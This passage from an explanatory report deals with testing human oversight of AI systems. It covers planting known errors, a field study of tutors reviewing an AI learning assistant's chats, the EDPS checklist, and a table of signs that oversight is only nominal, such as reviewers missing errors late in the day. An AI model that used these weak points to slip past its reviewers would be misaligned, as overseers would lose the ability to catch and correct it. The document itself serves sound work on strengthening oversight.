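Testers can plant an error only if somebody knows the right answer, which is easy to establish for an account number and much harder for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups in its hiring software, and raises the question of whether the deployer's overseer would be bound by that idea of fairness. When the right answer is in doubt, it is hard to prove that the overseer relied on the system too much, and the paper concludes that expert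 testimony is the only workable evidence for now.

This problem also arose in a field study with much lower stakes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed completed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week, from material totalling 2,493 interactions.

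The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the job repetitive, and one described it as "like a chore". They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. In week 9 the researchers made six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and replies to the tutors' comments. They also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' requests.

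The filter made the work more interesting, and the sharing page created some sense of community. Seven of the eight tutors then gave higher ratings for mastery, meaning how well they understood the task and their effect on it. But they remained unsure whether their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once. They also had no common standard for how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that what looked like a problem in one chat looked like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody has to set that standard, because an interface can only display one that already exists.

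The study covered only eight participants and three weeks of the new interface, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work and didn't measure how many errors they caught. The popular filter might lower the catch rate, because errors in dull conversations would go unread. A company that adopts such a filter should still assign some cases at random.

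### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, includes several of these tests. It asks whether the organisation:

- tracks figures such as the error detection rate and the override frequency, and reports them to management
- sets a maximum workload for each shift and measures operators' average reaction time
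- regularly plants anomalies, where this harms nobody, and records how accurately and quickly operators respond
- audits a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes
- periodically has operators decide without the system
- lets operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal

The checklist sets no pass marks, so an institution could tick the box for planted anomalies even if its operators miss nearly all of them. Average reaction time also hides the slow cases. The EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance. It also says a system should not be in use yet if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, a point that override statistics tend to obscure.

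An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists or that overseers have heard of automation bias, but neither fact shows that the oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where its answers are unclear. That is reasonable for low-risk systems, but a checklist answer can be clear and wrong, so high-risk systems need some tests with planted errors regardless of the checklist results.

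They also don't say how often to retest. Retesting after a new version of the system or a change of staff seems sensible, and the EDPS also wants organisations to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system.

### Signs of nominal oversight

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The overseer presses stop and the action goes ahead | Repair the control, or hold the action until she approves it |
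| Many decisions come after the deadline | Send her fewer cases, add staff or lengthen the window |
| Decisions take less time than reading the file | Cut the caseload and remove any speed targets |
| She misses errors that only outside records reveal | Give her those records, and let her judge before seeing the system's answer |
| She catches errors in the morning but not late in the day | Shorten shifts and rotate tasks |
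| Refusing takes far more work than approving, or has harmed someone's career | Make refusal as easy as approval and protect those who object |
| Reviewers disagree about what counts as an error | Have a named person set the standard |
| Nobody can say what share of errors reviewers catch | Plant some |

If the catch rate stays low after the company has tried the appropriate remedies, the company should stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard. If spending caps, holds and automatic checks aren't enough to make the agent acceptable without the reviewer, the company has to stop letting it make payments.
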